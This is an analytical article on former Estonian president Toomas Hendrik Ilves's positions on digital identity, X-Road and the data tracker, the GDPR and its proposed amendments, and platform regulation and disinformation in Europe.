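# Toomas Hendrik Ilves on regulating Big Tech, platforms and data in Europe

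## Who is Toomas Hendrik Ilves, and what idea of the state lies behind these views?

Toomas Hendrik Ilves is an Estonian politician and diplomat who served as president of Estonia from 2006 to 2016. He is known abroad mostly for advocating digital government. In and out of office, he has also argued about what governments, technology companies and the European Union owe people online, which has led him to take positions on personal data, the duties of large online platforms and Europe's weakness in technology. These positions draw on Estonia's experience of building public services around a state-issued digital identity, and on an idea of the state that he takes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke.

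Ilves came to the subject while he was ambassador in Washington, from 1993 to 1996. Estonia had regained its independence from the Soviet Union in 1991 and was very poor. In *Former Estonian President Toomas Hendrik Ilves Q&A*, an interview for the British innovation foundation Nesta, he recalled trying Mosaic, an early web browser, and deciding that this was a field where Estonia could start level with everyone else. He proposed putting computers in every school and connecting them. The programme, Tiger Leap, began at the end of 1996, and all schools were online by 1998, according to *President Toomas Hendrik Ilves*, a profile from e-Estonia, the country's showcase for digital government. The programme had many opponents, and Ilves told Nesta that for about a year almost every issue of the teachers' union weekly carried an article attacking him.

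Ilves was foreign minister for most of the years from 1996 to 2002 and entered the European Parliament in 2004. Estonia's president has little executive power, so as president he influenced digital policy mainly by persuasion and by chairing boards and panels, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Biography* of him lists. He chaired the EU Task Force on eHealth in 2011–12 and then, at the European Commission's invitation, the steering board of the European Cloud Partnership from 2012 to 2014. In 2013 he chaired a panel on internet governance for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, and in 2014–15 he co-chaired the advisory panel for the World Bank's 2016 report on digital development, *Digital Dividends*.

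After his presidency, he was a visiting fellow at Stanford University. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a policy institute in Washington, lists him as a Distinguished Nonresident Fellow and mentions a book in progress on democracy in the digital era. In April 2025, after almost twenty years outside party politics, he joined Volt, a small pan-European party that wants a federal Europe. In the statement printed in Volt UK's *Former President of the Republic of Estonia Toomas Hendrik Ilves joins Volt* (2025), he said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a hostile American administration had made him ask whether the European way of life would survive.

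### The Estonian system

Ilves usually begins with the security problem that people on the internet cannot be sure whom they are dealing with. In a 2017 talk to the Boston Global Forum, he said that the common way to prove who you are, an email address plus a password, dated from when a few thousand academics shared a network and posed little threat to one another, but billions of people now depend on it.

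Estonia's answer, which he dates to 2001, was a chip card for every resident. The holder needs both the card and a secret code to log in, so stealing only one of them isn't enough. The chip holds a cryptographic key, and the state vouches that the key belongs to that person, as it does with a passport. Estonia also gave the card's digital signature legal force, so people can sign binding documents online.

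Everyone must have a card, but using it is optional. Ilves defended the requirement on practical grounds, saying that where digital identity is voluntary, between 15 and 25 percent of people take it up, and no ministry or company will build a service that most of the population cannot use. The government splits the cost of certifying each transaction with a consortium of banks.

X-Road, the second part of the system, carries data between databases. Each agency keeps its own records on its own servers, and there is no master database. When the police need something from the population register, their system requests it over X-Road, an encrypted channel that checks who is asking and protects the reply from alteration on the way. When a child is born, the hospital notifies the population register, which passes the information to the health insurance fund, so the parents do not have to carry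 papers between offices. Estonia chose this design partly because it could not afford one big data centre. Ilves thinks it is also safer. He compares an ordinary centralised system to a castle in which anyone who gets past the moat and the wall can enter every room. In the Estonian castle, he says, an intruder is stuck in one room with one person's data.

That depends on the identity being reliable, and in 2017 it had a flaw. Ilves told the Boston audience that the flaw was in the cards' chips, and that Estonia had disclosed it publicly and switched to a different form of encryption.

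The third part is the Data Tracker, a log that opened on the state portal in 2017 and lets people see who has looked at their records. Here too, the state does not record everything centrally. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each database owner has to build its own reporting service to a common specification, and the portal displays the results together.

Problems showed up in the log almost at once. In 2017 ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reported a newspaper's finding that many bodies, including the Unemployment Insurance Fund and notaries, were regularly viewing data without a valid legal reason. Some of this came from careless design. When a family doctor opened a patient's file, for example, the system also displayed the patient's close relatives and their identity codes. The episode seems to be both a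 failure of the Estonian state and evidence that the log worked.

The larger weakness is that the data tracker covers few databases. Joining has been voluntary, and Tähismaa (2026), in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*, reported that only 22 of more than 300 state databases had done so. On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill to make joining compulsory, which parliament has still to pass. The bill would bring in the databases of the police and the security service, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026), although people under surveillance would learn of it only after the proceedings had ended. So for nine years the typical Estonian has been able to check only a small part of what the state does with their data. Until the bill takes effect, citizens cannot see every official who opens their file, although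 some descriptions of Estonia say they can.

A log of who has viewed data also doesn't determine who is allowed to view it. In the summer of 2025 the justice minister cut off the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, from a register of bank data. An inspection had found that the unit was obtaining people's bank statements without an adequate legal basis, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). The Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws respect the constitution, held that parliament should decide whether an agency may see such records, and parliament took more than a year to do so.

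### The Munich speech of January 2014

Ilves gave the best-known statement of the theory behind these views at the Munich Security Conference on 31 January 2014. Less than eight months earlier, newspapers had begun publishing Edward Snowden's documents on mass surveillance by American intelligence. The panel that day was titled "Rebooting Trust? Freedom vs. Security in Cyberspace", according to the EastWest Institute's *John Mroz Chairs Panel at Munich Security Conference* (2014).

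In *Opening address at Munich Security Conference Cyber 31 January 2014*, Ilves (2014) argues that the state has to defend all of society's digital life, well beyond military networks, because an attacker no longer needs tanks to paralyse a country that depends on digital services. A quarter of Estonian voters cast their ballots online, and nearly all prescriptions, tax returns and banking had gone digital. In April 2007, a flood of bogus traffic knocked out the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers.

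He then turned to what the same technology does to individuals. He said that phones, card payments and search engines make a person as visible as a nineteenth-century villager, and that companies' data can reveal more than Orwell's Big Brother could have learned. He regards companies as a greater threat to privacy than the state. On the rules that apply, he quoted John Perry Barlow, a lyricist and internet activist who told governments in 1996 that their legal concepts did not apply online. Ilves said Barlow was right, "and we see the result".

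Ilves thinks life online resembles what Thomas Hobbes called the state of nature, a war of all against all with no common authority. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign powerful enough to impose order. Ilves said democracies rely instead on John Locke's remedy, a contract between government and citizens, but that online "we have no Lockean contract between the government and the citizenry". He said the digital age still needed its own Locke, Jefferson and Voltaire.

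Authoritarian governments use control to escape the state of nature. Later in the speech, Ilves described a conflict between countries that want states to rule and censor the internet and democracies that want companies, engineers and civil society to share in running it. He complained that the first group was using the surveillance scandal to support its case. Restrictive laws would help that group. He said freedom and security could be compatible because a secure online identity is "a precondition for full internet freedom".

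He described identity as a term of the contract in the Boston talk, a link he had not made at Munich three years earlier. In Boston he said citizens give up the use of force to the state in return for protection, and concluded that a democratic state responsible for its citizens' security "must offer this", meaning a guaranteed digital identity. On this view, identity is the first thing the state owes under the contract, because without it the state cannot protect anyone online.

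Ilves's use of Locke is a bit loose, since Hobbes also founded the state on an agreement. In Locke's version, the government holds its power on trust, within limits, and the people may take that power back if it breaks the terms. A Lockean contract for the internet would therefore have to set out what the government may not do, and Ilves said little about this in the Munich speech. That June at CyCon, a conference on cyber conflict in Tallinn, Ilves (2014) went a little further and called for credible national and international law against "backdoors and snooping". (A backdoor is a deliberate way around encryption.) In Estonia the limits come from the log, the Chancellor of Justice and parliament, and these parts of the system have lagged. The identity card dates from 2001, while the log opened sixteen years later and still covers fewer than a tenth of the state's databases.

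Some people would not accept the contract in the first place. *The Estonian President and Baroness Neville-Jones in Conversation on Cyber Security* (Squire, 2013) described a London debate in which Pauline Neville-Jones, a British politician and security specialist, argued that information technology had returned power to civil society and that individuals must now take more responsibility for their own security. Ilves replied that security is the state's primary function and that the private sector cannot guarantee who people are. He has the stronger argument on identity, because even a careful individual cannot produce I.D. alone. But Squire also noted that people in some Western countries strongly resist government involvement with personal data, as Britain's reaction to proposed identity cards showed. The contract depends on consent, and Estonians' agreement to it does not mean that the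 British have agreed.

Anonymity is a harder question for Ilves, because a state that can vouch for everyone online may also be able to find everyone online, which is what a dissident fears. In Boston he said that he did not want to get into the question. He cited an American regulator that had asked for public comments on internet rules and received a million fake ones. That is a good reason to check identity in a public consultation, but it has little bearing on whether people should be identifiable when they read or argue. He also cited Estonia's rankings, which were first in Europe for cyber security, according to a United Nations agency, and first in the world for online freedom, according to Freedom House. These show that a country can be secure without being repressive. But as he mentioned himself, the same security ranking put Russia and China at the top of their regions, so repressive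 governments can evidently have secure systems too.

Ilves blamed much of the trouble on a failure of education. In 1959 the British chemist and novelist C. P. Snow had complained in "The Two Cultures" that scientists and literary intellectuals could not talk to each other. Ilves said at Munich that engineers who know nothing of liberal democracy now invent better ways to track people because they can and because "it's cool", while humanists, including politicians and lawyers, do not understand the technology. His example was people who believe that collecting metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, means that the government reads their emails. They are wrong, but people who worry about metadata are worrying about the same kind of inference Ilves had warned of minutes earlier, when he said that card payments alone could reveal a pregnancy. He suggests modest remedies, with more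 mathematics for humanists and some reading in ethics for technologists. He makes the same complaint about legislators when he explains why Europe lags in technology.

### The four EU laws

A contract between citizens and their government does not by itself bind Google or Facebook, so governments have to pass laws that do. In Europe, the main ones come from the EU.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, governs when organisations may collect and use personal data. It also gives people rights over their data, such as the right to see it and in some cases to have it erased. The GDPR may soon change. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position on a bill that would loosen some of the EU's data protection rules, including for training AI.

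The Digital Services Act (DSA) became law in 2022 and has applied in full since February 2024. It sets out what online services must do about illegal content, and requires the largest ones to assess and reduce wider risks to society. In August 2026, the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to this group as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026).

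The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also from 2022 and applicable since May 2023, is a competition law. It designates the most powerful digital companies as "gatekeepers" and sets rules in advance for how they may treat rivals and users, so that regulators do not have to prove abuse case by case.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, banning a few uses, setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, and requiring only disclosure for some others. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to Buza and Vaithyanathan, the Act's transparency rules and the EU AI Office's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

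## Who should control personal data, and does the GDPR get it right?

In 2013, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the GDPR, Ilves argued in several speeches that people should worry less about the state and more about how companies use their data. On 23 January he told data protection experts in Brussels that the state is the only "fundamental guarantor of a citizen's digital life" and must step in where the market has failed to protect people's data. According to Nielsen's *Estonian President*, he said people should be "much less concerned today about the state being the bad guy", though he acknowledged that this danger remained. At CyCon that June, in a speech covered in Leyden's *Big Brother?* (2013), he said citizens should worry instead about what social networks and supermarkets do with their data.

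Estonian World's *President Ilves in London* describes a London speech in which Ilves called these companies "Little Sister", in contrast to Orwell's Big Brother, the state. Little Sister is the free app or loyalty card that "knows everything about you and then tells everybody".

The preference for the state makes sense if you accept the Lockean contract, since voters can dismiss a government but have no such power over a supermarket. But governments can obtain the data that companies collect, which weakens this argument. On the day of the Brussels panel, Google published figures showing that EU governments had asked for data on 9,240 users in the second half of 2012. Nielsen reported that Google had refused more than half of the requests from France, Germany, Italy and Spain because they were too broad, unlawful or badly filed. Another panellist, the Dutch security professor Bart Jacobs,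 said that Western states also took part in digital espionage, and that the Netherlands was debating whether its police could hack into computers abroad.

Snowden's documents, which began to appear in the week of Ilves's CyCon speech, described PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained data from Google, Facebook and other companies. Governments can therefore obtain the data that companies collect, so whether companies or governments are worse matters less than Ilves suggested.

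In *Digital optimism prevails* (February 2015), Väljataga argued that enthusiasm for technology had pushed privacy aside in Estonia, and named Ilves as one of the best-known spokesmen for that enthusiasm. Estonia still made telecoms companies store records of their customers' communications, although the EU's Court of Justice had struck down the directive behind that rule in April 2014. WikiLeaks had revealed that Estonia paid more than a million euros to license FinFisher, spyware that can read a computer's files and intercept Skype calls. The chairman of the parliamentary committee responsible replied that nobody may sift through state secrets "simply out of curiosity".

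Ilves answered this kind of worry years later in an interview with the Luxembourg magazine Delano. He said that strict laws govern who may see data, that the authorities can quickly detect and punish misuse, and that digital records have improved privacy because the system logs every access. That is a decent answer for medical files, but it doesn't address Väljataga's examples, because a log of database queries doesn't reveal spyware. On phone records, the Court of Justice largely agreed with the critics. In a March 2021 ruling on a case that began with an Estonian theft conviction, it held that the authorities may obtain revealing phone records only to fight serious crime or serious threats to public security, and that the prosecutor running the investigation cannot approve the request.

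The identity system itself is also a worry. Therrien (2019), then Canada's privacy commissioner, told members of parliament that a common digital identifier could, in the worst case, give the government a single profile of each person. Estonia's separate databases make such a profile harder to build, but they share a personal code that would make them easier to join.

### Altered records

Ilves sees data integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered data without permission, as a bigger concern than privacy. He told Lifehacker that you might feel annoyed if someone publishes your bank account, but it can be fatal if someone changes the record of your blood type. In London he asked what happens when an intruder can change what is in your bank account as well as see it. At a Munich discussion, according to eesti.ca's *Ilves defined today's most acute cyber problems*, he also said that connected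 devices may behave unpredictably if someone feeds them false data.

Estonia's protection against tampering, which Ilves dates to 2007–08, uses a kind of blockchain. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of each record and adds it to a chain of fingerprints that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The record itself stays in its ordinary database. If anyone later changes it, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the chain. The system makes tampering detectable, but it doesn't prevent it or stop people from reading the record.

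Ilves's examples favour his ranking because he compares a minor leak with a lethal alteration. The order could easily reverse if the leak revealed the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. Alterations are also sometimes easier to undo. A hospital that notices a wrong blood type in time can correct it, but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, intact and confidential. It counts both unauthorised alteration and unauthorised disclosure as data breaches, and doesn't rank one above the other.

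Ilves also told Delano that a leak like the one involving racing driver Michael Schumacher's medical records could not happen in Estonia. That seems too confident. In February 2024 intruders copied the loyalty-card database of Apotheka, an Estonian pharmacy chain, which held data on close to 700,000 people, about half the population. A state log does not protect against such a theft, although the case supports his warning about loyalty cards.

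### The fifth freedom and "real ownership"

On 2 February 2016 Ilves proposed to the European Parliament that the EU add a "fifth freedom", the free movement of data, to the four freedoms of the single market. Services now depend on data, so a service cannot be provided across a border if its data cannot cross. In the speech, which Estonian World published as *President Ilves to the European Parliament*, he said it was easier to ship olive oil from Sicily to the Arctic than to send an iTunes song across a border. He later explained that he had been unable to buy an album for his Latvian wife because his account was Estonian. Estonian World's *Estonia and the road to the free movement of data in Europe* noted that Apple's policies might have contributed to the problem.

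Ilves argued that Europe will not unlock the value in personal data unless people own their data and are free to decide how it is used. The idea is that people will let data travel if they can control where it goes. Andrus Ansip, a former Estonian prime minister who was then a vice-president of the European Commission, likewise saw "no contradiction" between privacy and free data flows, according to IAPP's *Talking free data and the GDPR with Commission VP Andrus Ansip*.

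Ilves said that the coming GDPR recognised this principle and would give individuals "real ownership of their data", meaning the right to control its use and pass it on to third parties. He expected it to create new markets and reduce paperwork. His view was more favourable than the official Estonian one. Väljataga reported that both the government and the country's data protection authority had thought the draft put a disproportionate burden on business.

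Ilves was right that the GDPR aims both to protect personal data and to let it move freely. Its full title mentions both aims, and its first article forbids member states from restricting the flow of personal data within the EU on data protection grounds. In 2018 the EU passed a companion law that bans most national rules requiring companies to keep non-personal data in one country.

The GDPR doesn't give people "ownership" of their data in the usual sense. An owner can normally keep others from using a thing, and the GDPR gives people no general power to do that. An organisation can process personal data on any of six legal grounds, including consent, a contract, a legal duty, a public task and the organisation's own "legitimate interests". The right of access entitles people to a copy of their data and an explanation of its use, but doesn't stop the use. The right to erasure applies only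 in listed situations, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data. It also has exceptions, including for legal duties and freedom of expression, so an Estonian can't have the tax office delete a tax record simply because they want it gone.

Portability comes closest to what Ilves described, because it lets people take their data to another provider in a machine-readable form. But it covers only data that people have provided, and only when the processing is based on consent or a contract. It does not apply when a public authority processes data for its official tasks, which is where Ilves hoped to cut paperwork. People also make very little use of it, according to *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review of the evidence by Martin and von Grafenstein.

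The GDPR's preamble uses the word "control", which is more accurate than "ownership" and may be the better aim. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, whereas someone who sells a thing cannot take it back. Much personal data also concerns more than one person. For example, it is hard to say whether the payer or the payee would own the record of a payment.

Ilves appears to have said very little in public about the GDPR since it began to apply in 2018. In May 2019 he described Europe as a third model beside the American and Chinese ones, with much stricter data protection rules, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian ex-president warns of authoritarian regimes with large data analysis capabilities* (2019). He did not say how well the rules worked. In CEPA's *Europe's Tech Challenge*, an interview given after Donald Trump returned to office, he complained of European overregulation.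 He discussed the DMA and the AI Act but not the GDPR, though that omission is too little to show that he approves of it.

### A prescription at the border

His best example in 2016 was medical prescriptions. In Estonia he could use his electronic ID to collect medicine from any pharmacy, but the prescription was useless once he left the country. "Technologically there is no problem; it is in our laws", he told the Parliament (Marini, 2016, *E-stonian President Proposes a Fifth Freedom in EU*).

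Estonia and Finland were a good test of his diagnosis because Finland had adopted X-Road. The two countries agreed to connect their systems by April 2017. Estonian World quoted an official as saying that the platform was technologically ready but that some organisational and legal points were still under negotiation. Finns could use their prescriptions in Estonian pharmacies from around the end of 2018, and Estonians could do the same in Finland in 2020. So even two friendly neighbours with compatible software took nearly three years from the speech to get the service working in one direction, and more than four to get it working in both.

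Ilves told Nesta that the service did not work even with Latvia, and that the technology could be running across Europe within months if politicians decided to do it. That is probably too optimistic, because countries sell the same drug under different names and in different packs. They would have to agree on common codes, and pharmacists would need to know which substitutions the other country's rules permit. But most of this still depends on agreement between governments, as he says.

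The EU has since passed the European Health Data Space regulation. In force since March 2025, it requires every member state to exchange prescriptions and basic patient summaries by March 2029, thirteen years after the speech. Scans, test results and hospital discharge reports follow in 2031. Patients will be able to see who has opened their records, much as the Estonian log allows, and restrict access. This comes close to the "digital Schengen" for health care, named after Europe's passport-free travel zone, that Ilves described to Delano.

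The EU digital identity wallet supplies the other half of the Estonian model. By the end of 2026 each member state must offer a phone app that holds a state-backed identity and documents such as a driving licence. Using it is voluntary, so by Ilves's reasoning take-up will be low. The law partly addresses this by requiring banks, the largest platforms and others to accept the wallet when a customer wants to use it.

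### Has the GDPR held back innovation?

Ilves expected the GDPR to open new markets. Nicholas Martin, an innovation researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute, and the legal scholar Max von Grafenstein studied its effect on innovation. They expected the effect to be modest at most, but concluded that it is significant and negative.

They searched a database of academic papers, followed up the references and added surveys of German firms. Most of the papers compare Europe with another place, usually the United States, before and after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. If European firms fall behind after that date, the researchers attribute the gap to the GDPR only if nothing else explains it, and other explanations are hard to rule out.

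In surveys by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, between 56 and 100 percent of firms have said each year since 2020 that the GDPR made innovation projects fail or stopped them from starting. Bitkom has an interest in the answer, but a 2019 survey by the ZEW, an economic research institute, also found more harm than help. In it, 35 percent of firms said the GDPR had complicated innovation, 40 percent saw no effect and fewer than 5 percent said it had helped. Blind, Niebel and Rammer analysed the ZEW data up to 2020 and found no fall in total innovation, but a slight shift from new inventions towards improvements of existing products. Sales from new inventions fell by 0.9 percent, while sales from improved products rose by 1.8 percent.

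After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by roughly 22 to 25 percent relative to the United States and to earlier trends, mostly because American investors pulled back.

Martin and von Grafenstein rejected some of the best-known evidence on their own side. A widely cited study blamed the GDPR for the loss of a third of the apps in Google's store, but Google was removing low-quality apps at the time, and Apple's store had no similar decline. Another study found that by 2020 European firms stored 26 percent less data in the cloud than American firms, relative to earlier trends. The biggest drop was among manufacturers, who have no obvious reason to be affected most by a privacy law, and the American boom in AI investment could explain much of the gap.

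This makes their conclusion more believable, though the size of the effect is still unknown. The surveys record what firms believe, most of the measured effects are small, and most of the measurements end around 2021.

Medical researchers seem to have fared worse under the GDPR than online trackers, which is awkward for Ilves. Online tracking, the business of Little Sister, has largely recovered. European news sites served visitors about 87 third-party cookies just before the GDPR, 32 just after it and 58 later. The evidence on medical research is mostly anecdotal. One Nordic research group reported spending more time on compliance than on research. A Finnish study found that a national law on reusing health data, not the GDPR, had hurt research with medical registries, which fits Ilves's complaint about national rules. American companies dominate the new market for software that helps firms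 comply with the GDPR.

The two scholars disagree about the remedy. Martin would lower the requirements and make data easier to collect, use and share. Von Grafenstein thinks the GDPR is more flexible than most people realise, and blames legal uncertainty and anxious compliance departments, especially in Germany. For example, it already has generous exemptions for research that many institutions are afraid to use. Ilves's experience with prescriptions fits von Grafenstein's view a little better, since the obstacles came mostly from how each country applied its rules. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon goes further, arguing that competitiveness requires good regulation because businesses invest where they can rely on the rules.

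### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend the cookie rules and the AI Act. The Commission promised savings of €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

The biggest dispute is over what counts as personal data. Companies often replace names with codes, a technique called pseudonymisation, but whoever holds the key can still identify the people. The Commission wanted to establish that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could identify a person from them. That would have exempted many coded records from the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the member states kept the existing definition in their October position, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

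The member states were more accommodating on AI training. Companies could train models on personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, without asking first, though people could object. They could also use sensitive data under certain safeguards. The member states rejected the one idea campaigners had liked, which would have let people refuse tracking once in their browser instead of on every website. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Estonia voted against the position together with Germany and Austria. Germany had wanted an impact assessment first.

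Trade unions and consumer groups oppose the package. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reported on a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the package would weaken employees' rights over their data. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It can negotiate with the member states only after that, so the GDPR of 2018 still applies. Ilves does not seem to have commented on the proposal. The clause on AI training is hard to reconcile with the "freedom to decide" in his 2016 speech, because it only gives people a right to object after the fact.

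### American clouds

Most Europeans keep their data with American companies, regardless of the GDPR. Ilves raised this in July 2013, a month after the first Snowden stories, when he chaired the European Cloud Partnership's board. According to Postimees, he said that American firms supplied 95 percent of the cloud services used in the EU, and he called for European clouds under EU law. He also warned that security fears should not lead Europe to build isolated systems.

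By 2019 he was defending the American model, at least against the Chinese one. American companies collect enormous amounts of data, he said at a conference in Tallinn, but there is "no pipeline that goes to the US government". This is true if a pipeline means routine access to everything, but it is misleading for Europeans. American law lets intelligence agencies compel companies to hand over foreigners' communications without an individual warrant, and since 2018 it has explicitly required American firms to produce data under a valid order even if they store it abroad. The Court of Justice struck down one agreement on transatlantic data transfers in 2015 because of American surveillance, and struck down the next in 2020.

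His tone changed after Trump's return. He told CEPA that Europeans do not really trust the Chinese, and that he thought the American government was now going to some lengths to show that they should not trust it either. His examples were military, such as the interruption of satellite intelligence to Ukraine. He did not withdraw the 2019 remark or mention company data, but he no longer trusted Washington to restrain itself, as the remark had required.

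The GDPR cannot settle the problem, because an American provider in Europe has to obey American orders as well as European law. Europeans could use European providers or encrypt their data so that the provider cannot read them, but neither is easy at scale. *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda* (Blockmans, 2026) still describes a cloud market that the United States and China dominate. On 6 November 2026, Estonia joined its Nordic and Baltic neighbours in a declaration to reduce their dependence on a handful of technology suppliers, according to *Estonia Confronts Its Tech Dependence* (Teige, 2026).

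## What should social media companies and app stores answer for?

Most of Ilves's statements on what platforms owe the public came after the 2016 American election, when Russian operatives used Facebook and Twitter to reach voters. In autumn 2017, while Facebook was handing Russian propaganda ads to Congress, Ilves called for an international response "ranging from regulating social media to guarding our electrical grid" in *We need a global league to protect against cyberthreats to democracy*.

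His next long piece, published in January 2018 on Facebook's own website in a series about social media and democracy, was much more wary of legislation. Ilves (2018) argued that disinformation used to be hard to spread because editors stood in the way. The Soviet story that the CIA had created HIV took months to get from a small Indian newspaper to Europe, and he said it never caught on there. He gave editors too much credit, since the story had run in some 80 countries by 1987. Now, he argued, anyone can build a page that looks like a newspaper, and readers share it before they notice the fraud. He cited a BuzzFeed count showing that in the last three months of the 2016 US presidential campaign, the most popular false stories on Facebook drew 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments, against 7.3 million for the top stories from major news outlets. But he said nobody could tell whether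 this had changed any votes, partly because the companies would not release their data.

Ilves thought Germany's new law, which set fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to take down illegal posts, was a mistake. He overstated its reach when he described it as punishing any platform that left hate speech or fake news up for 24 hours. The law covered only content that was already criminal, deadlines ran from when a platform received a complaint, and the 24-hour limit applied only to obvious cases. His better objection was that authoritarian governments copy such laws to make their own censorship look respectable. Russia's parliament already had a version of the German bill, the kind of thing he had warned about at Munich in 2014.

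Ilves was firmer about "dark ads", political ads that only the users selected by a campaign can see. Rivals and journalists cannot rebut a message they don't know about. He wrote that voters and the press "are entitled to know the whole picture", and he welcomed Facebook's promise to publish its ads, though he did not ask for a law requiring it. He also compared the companies to the railways and power companies of the Industrial Revolution and predicted, without demanding it, that governments might end up regulating them as utilities.

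In an interview that spring he complained that social media "creates a news outlet without oversight", according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *President Ilves Discusses the Dangers of Fake News*, and warned again about bots, automated accounts that repeat a message until it looks popular. In June he discussed deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people. UkraineWorld's *Digital Society, Cybersecurity, And Anti-Disinformation* (2018) quotes him on how easily someone could fake a scene of a politician taking money. He also said Russians in St Petersburg had set up two Facebook pages, one for white nationalists and one for black Americans, and called both groups to the same spot in Texas. He was slightly wrong, because the second page was for Muslims, but rival crowds did face each other outside an Islamic centre in Houston in May 2016.

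In that interview, he proposed ridiculing Russian propaganda, denying visas to the people behind it, and making Russians who buy property in the West reveal who they are and where their money came from. These measures would hurt the people who commission disinformation, but none would require Facebook to do anything about a fake video.

### Two boards

Ilves endorsed legal duties for platforms as a member of the Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age, which the former UN secretary-general convened in 2018. In its final report, published in January 2020, the commission asked governments to force platforms to release data to independent researchers. It also asked governments to define political advertising in law rather than leave the definition to companies.

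Stephen Stedman, the commission's secretary general, explained the reasoning in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World*. In many countries polarisation and distrust were growing before the internet existed, and some of the best-known claims about social media had little evidence behind them. One was that YouTube's recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. The supporting research was thin, other research disputed it, and only YouTube had the data to settle the question. The commission also recommended fines for platforms that fail to label bots.

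Ilves helped present the report at Munich in February 2020. DW's *Study* (2020) lists 13 proposals, including a right for users to refuse all political ads. He told DW that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook data, tested its methods in poorer countries and brought them to Europe and America once it saw they worked. Two years earlier he had written more cautiously that nobody could tell which of the firm's boasts were true. That caution was wiser, since Britain's data regulator concluded in October 2020 that the firm had not worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some initial enquiries.

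That September he joined the Real Facebook Oversight Board, which was independent of Facebook. The Citizens, a British campaign group, had assembled it from the company's critics, including the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote a well-known book on surveillance capitalism. Facebook was then setting up an official Oversight Board to hear appeals from users whose posts the company had removed, and had committed $130 million to it, according to Paul (2020), in *Facebook critics launch rival oversight board*.

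The critics thought the official board would start too late for the American election. Good Morning America's *Critics call for Facebook to protect democracy with 3 urgent steps* reports what they wanted:

- a ban on paid ads mentioning the presidential result, from election night until one candidate had been declared the winner and the other had conceded
- labels on posts about the result during the same period
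- removal of posts that incited violence, which Facebook's own rules already prohibited

According to Fortune (2020), Facebook replied that the group's members were mostly longtime critics using a new channel for old criticisms, and one of its executives called them "the fake board". But a week after the group made its demands, Facebook announced that it would stop all American political ads when the polls closed, and it kept the ban until the following March. The group had addressed its three demands to the company, not lawmakers, but on its page, The Citizens' *The Real Facebook Oversight Board*, it also calls for outside regulation.

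The legal duties Ilves has backed are mostly duties to disclose who paid for an ad, which accounts are automated, and what the data show. He backed most of them as one signatory among many. He opposed the one content-removal law he discussed in detail, and he has proposed no legal duty on deepfakes. He may also want platforms to know who their users are. Literary Hub's *Is There Still a Chance Digital Innovation Can Improve Democracy?* summarises a podcast in which he argued that doing away with anonymity gives citizens more power. He avoided the subject in his Boston talk.

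### Does experience protect people?

Ilves thinks some countries need less protection than others. In a 2022 interview with CEPA, he said the Baltic states, Poland and the Czech Republic were "pretty good at ignoring" Russian disinformation because people who have lived with it learn to recognise it and even laugh at it. He gave the example of a false story that German soldiers stationed in Lithuania had raped local women, which Lithuanians didn't believe.

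It is a good example, but the authorities helped. The claim reached the speaker of Lithuania's parliament by email in February 2017, and the police quickly announced that they had found no victim and no witness. Ilves described a similar official effort in a Charlie Rose interview posted on estonia.ee. He said that Estonia did not interfere with disinformation but monitored it carefully and made it public. He added that false stories about vaccines had been rather more successful there than political ones, which suggests that people who can spot Kremlin propaganda can still fall for other kinds. By the time of the CEPA interview, all three Baltic governments had gone beyond monitoring and blocked Russian television channels, which they did around the time of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Roughly a quarter of Estonians and more than a third of Latvians speak Russian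 at home. It is hard to say how much of the resistance since then comes from experience and how much from the bans.

### The case against the EU's platform laws

In the same interview, he made his fullest attack on the DSA and the DMA, which the EU was about to adopt. He said Europe was building "models of protectionism" rather than a liberal-democratic model of technology regulation. He compared it to Argentina under Juan Perón, who as president after 1946 shut out imports to build up domestic industry, and he blamed Perón for the country's long decline. He said Europe could not create private investment through legislation, so it was damaging its own security "with the goal of 'getting the Americans'", echoing the interviewer, who had asked why Europeans were so determined to "get" the Americans. CEPA says it keeps a strict policy of intellectual independence.

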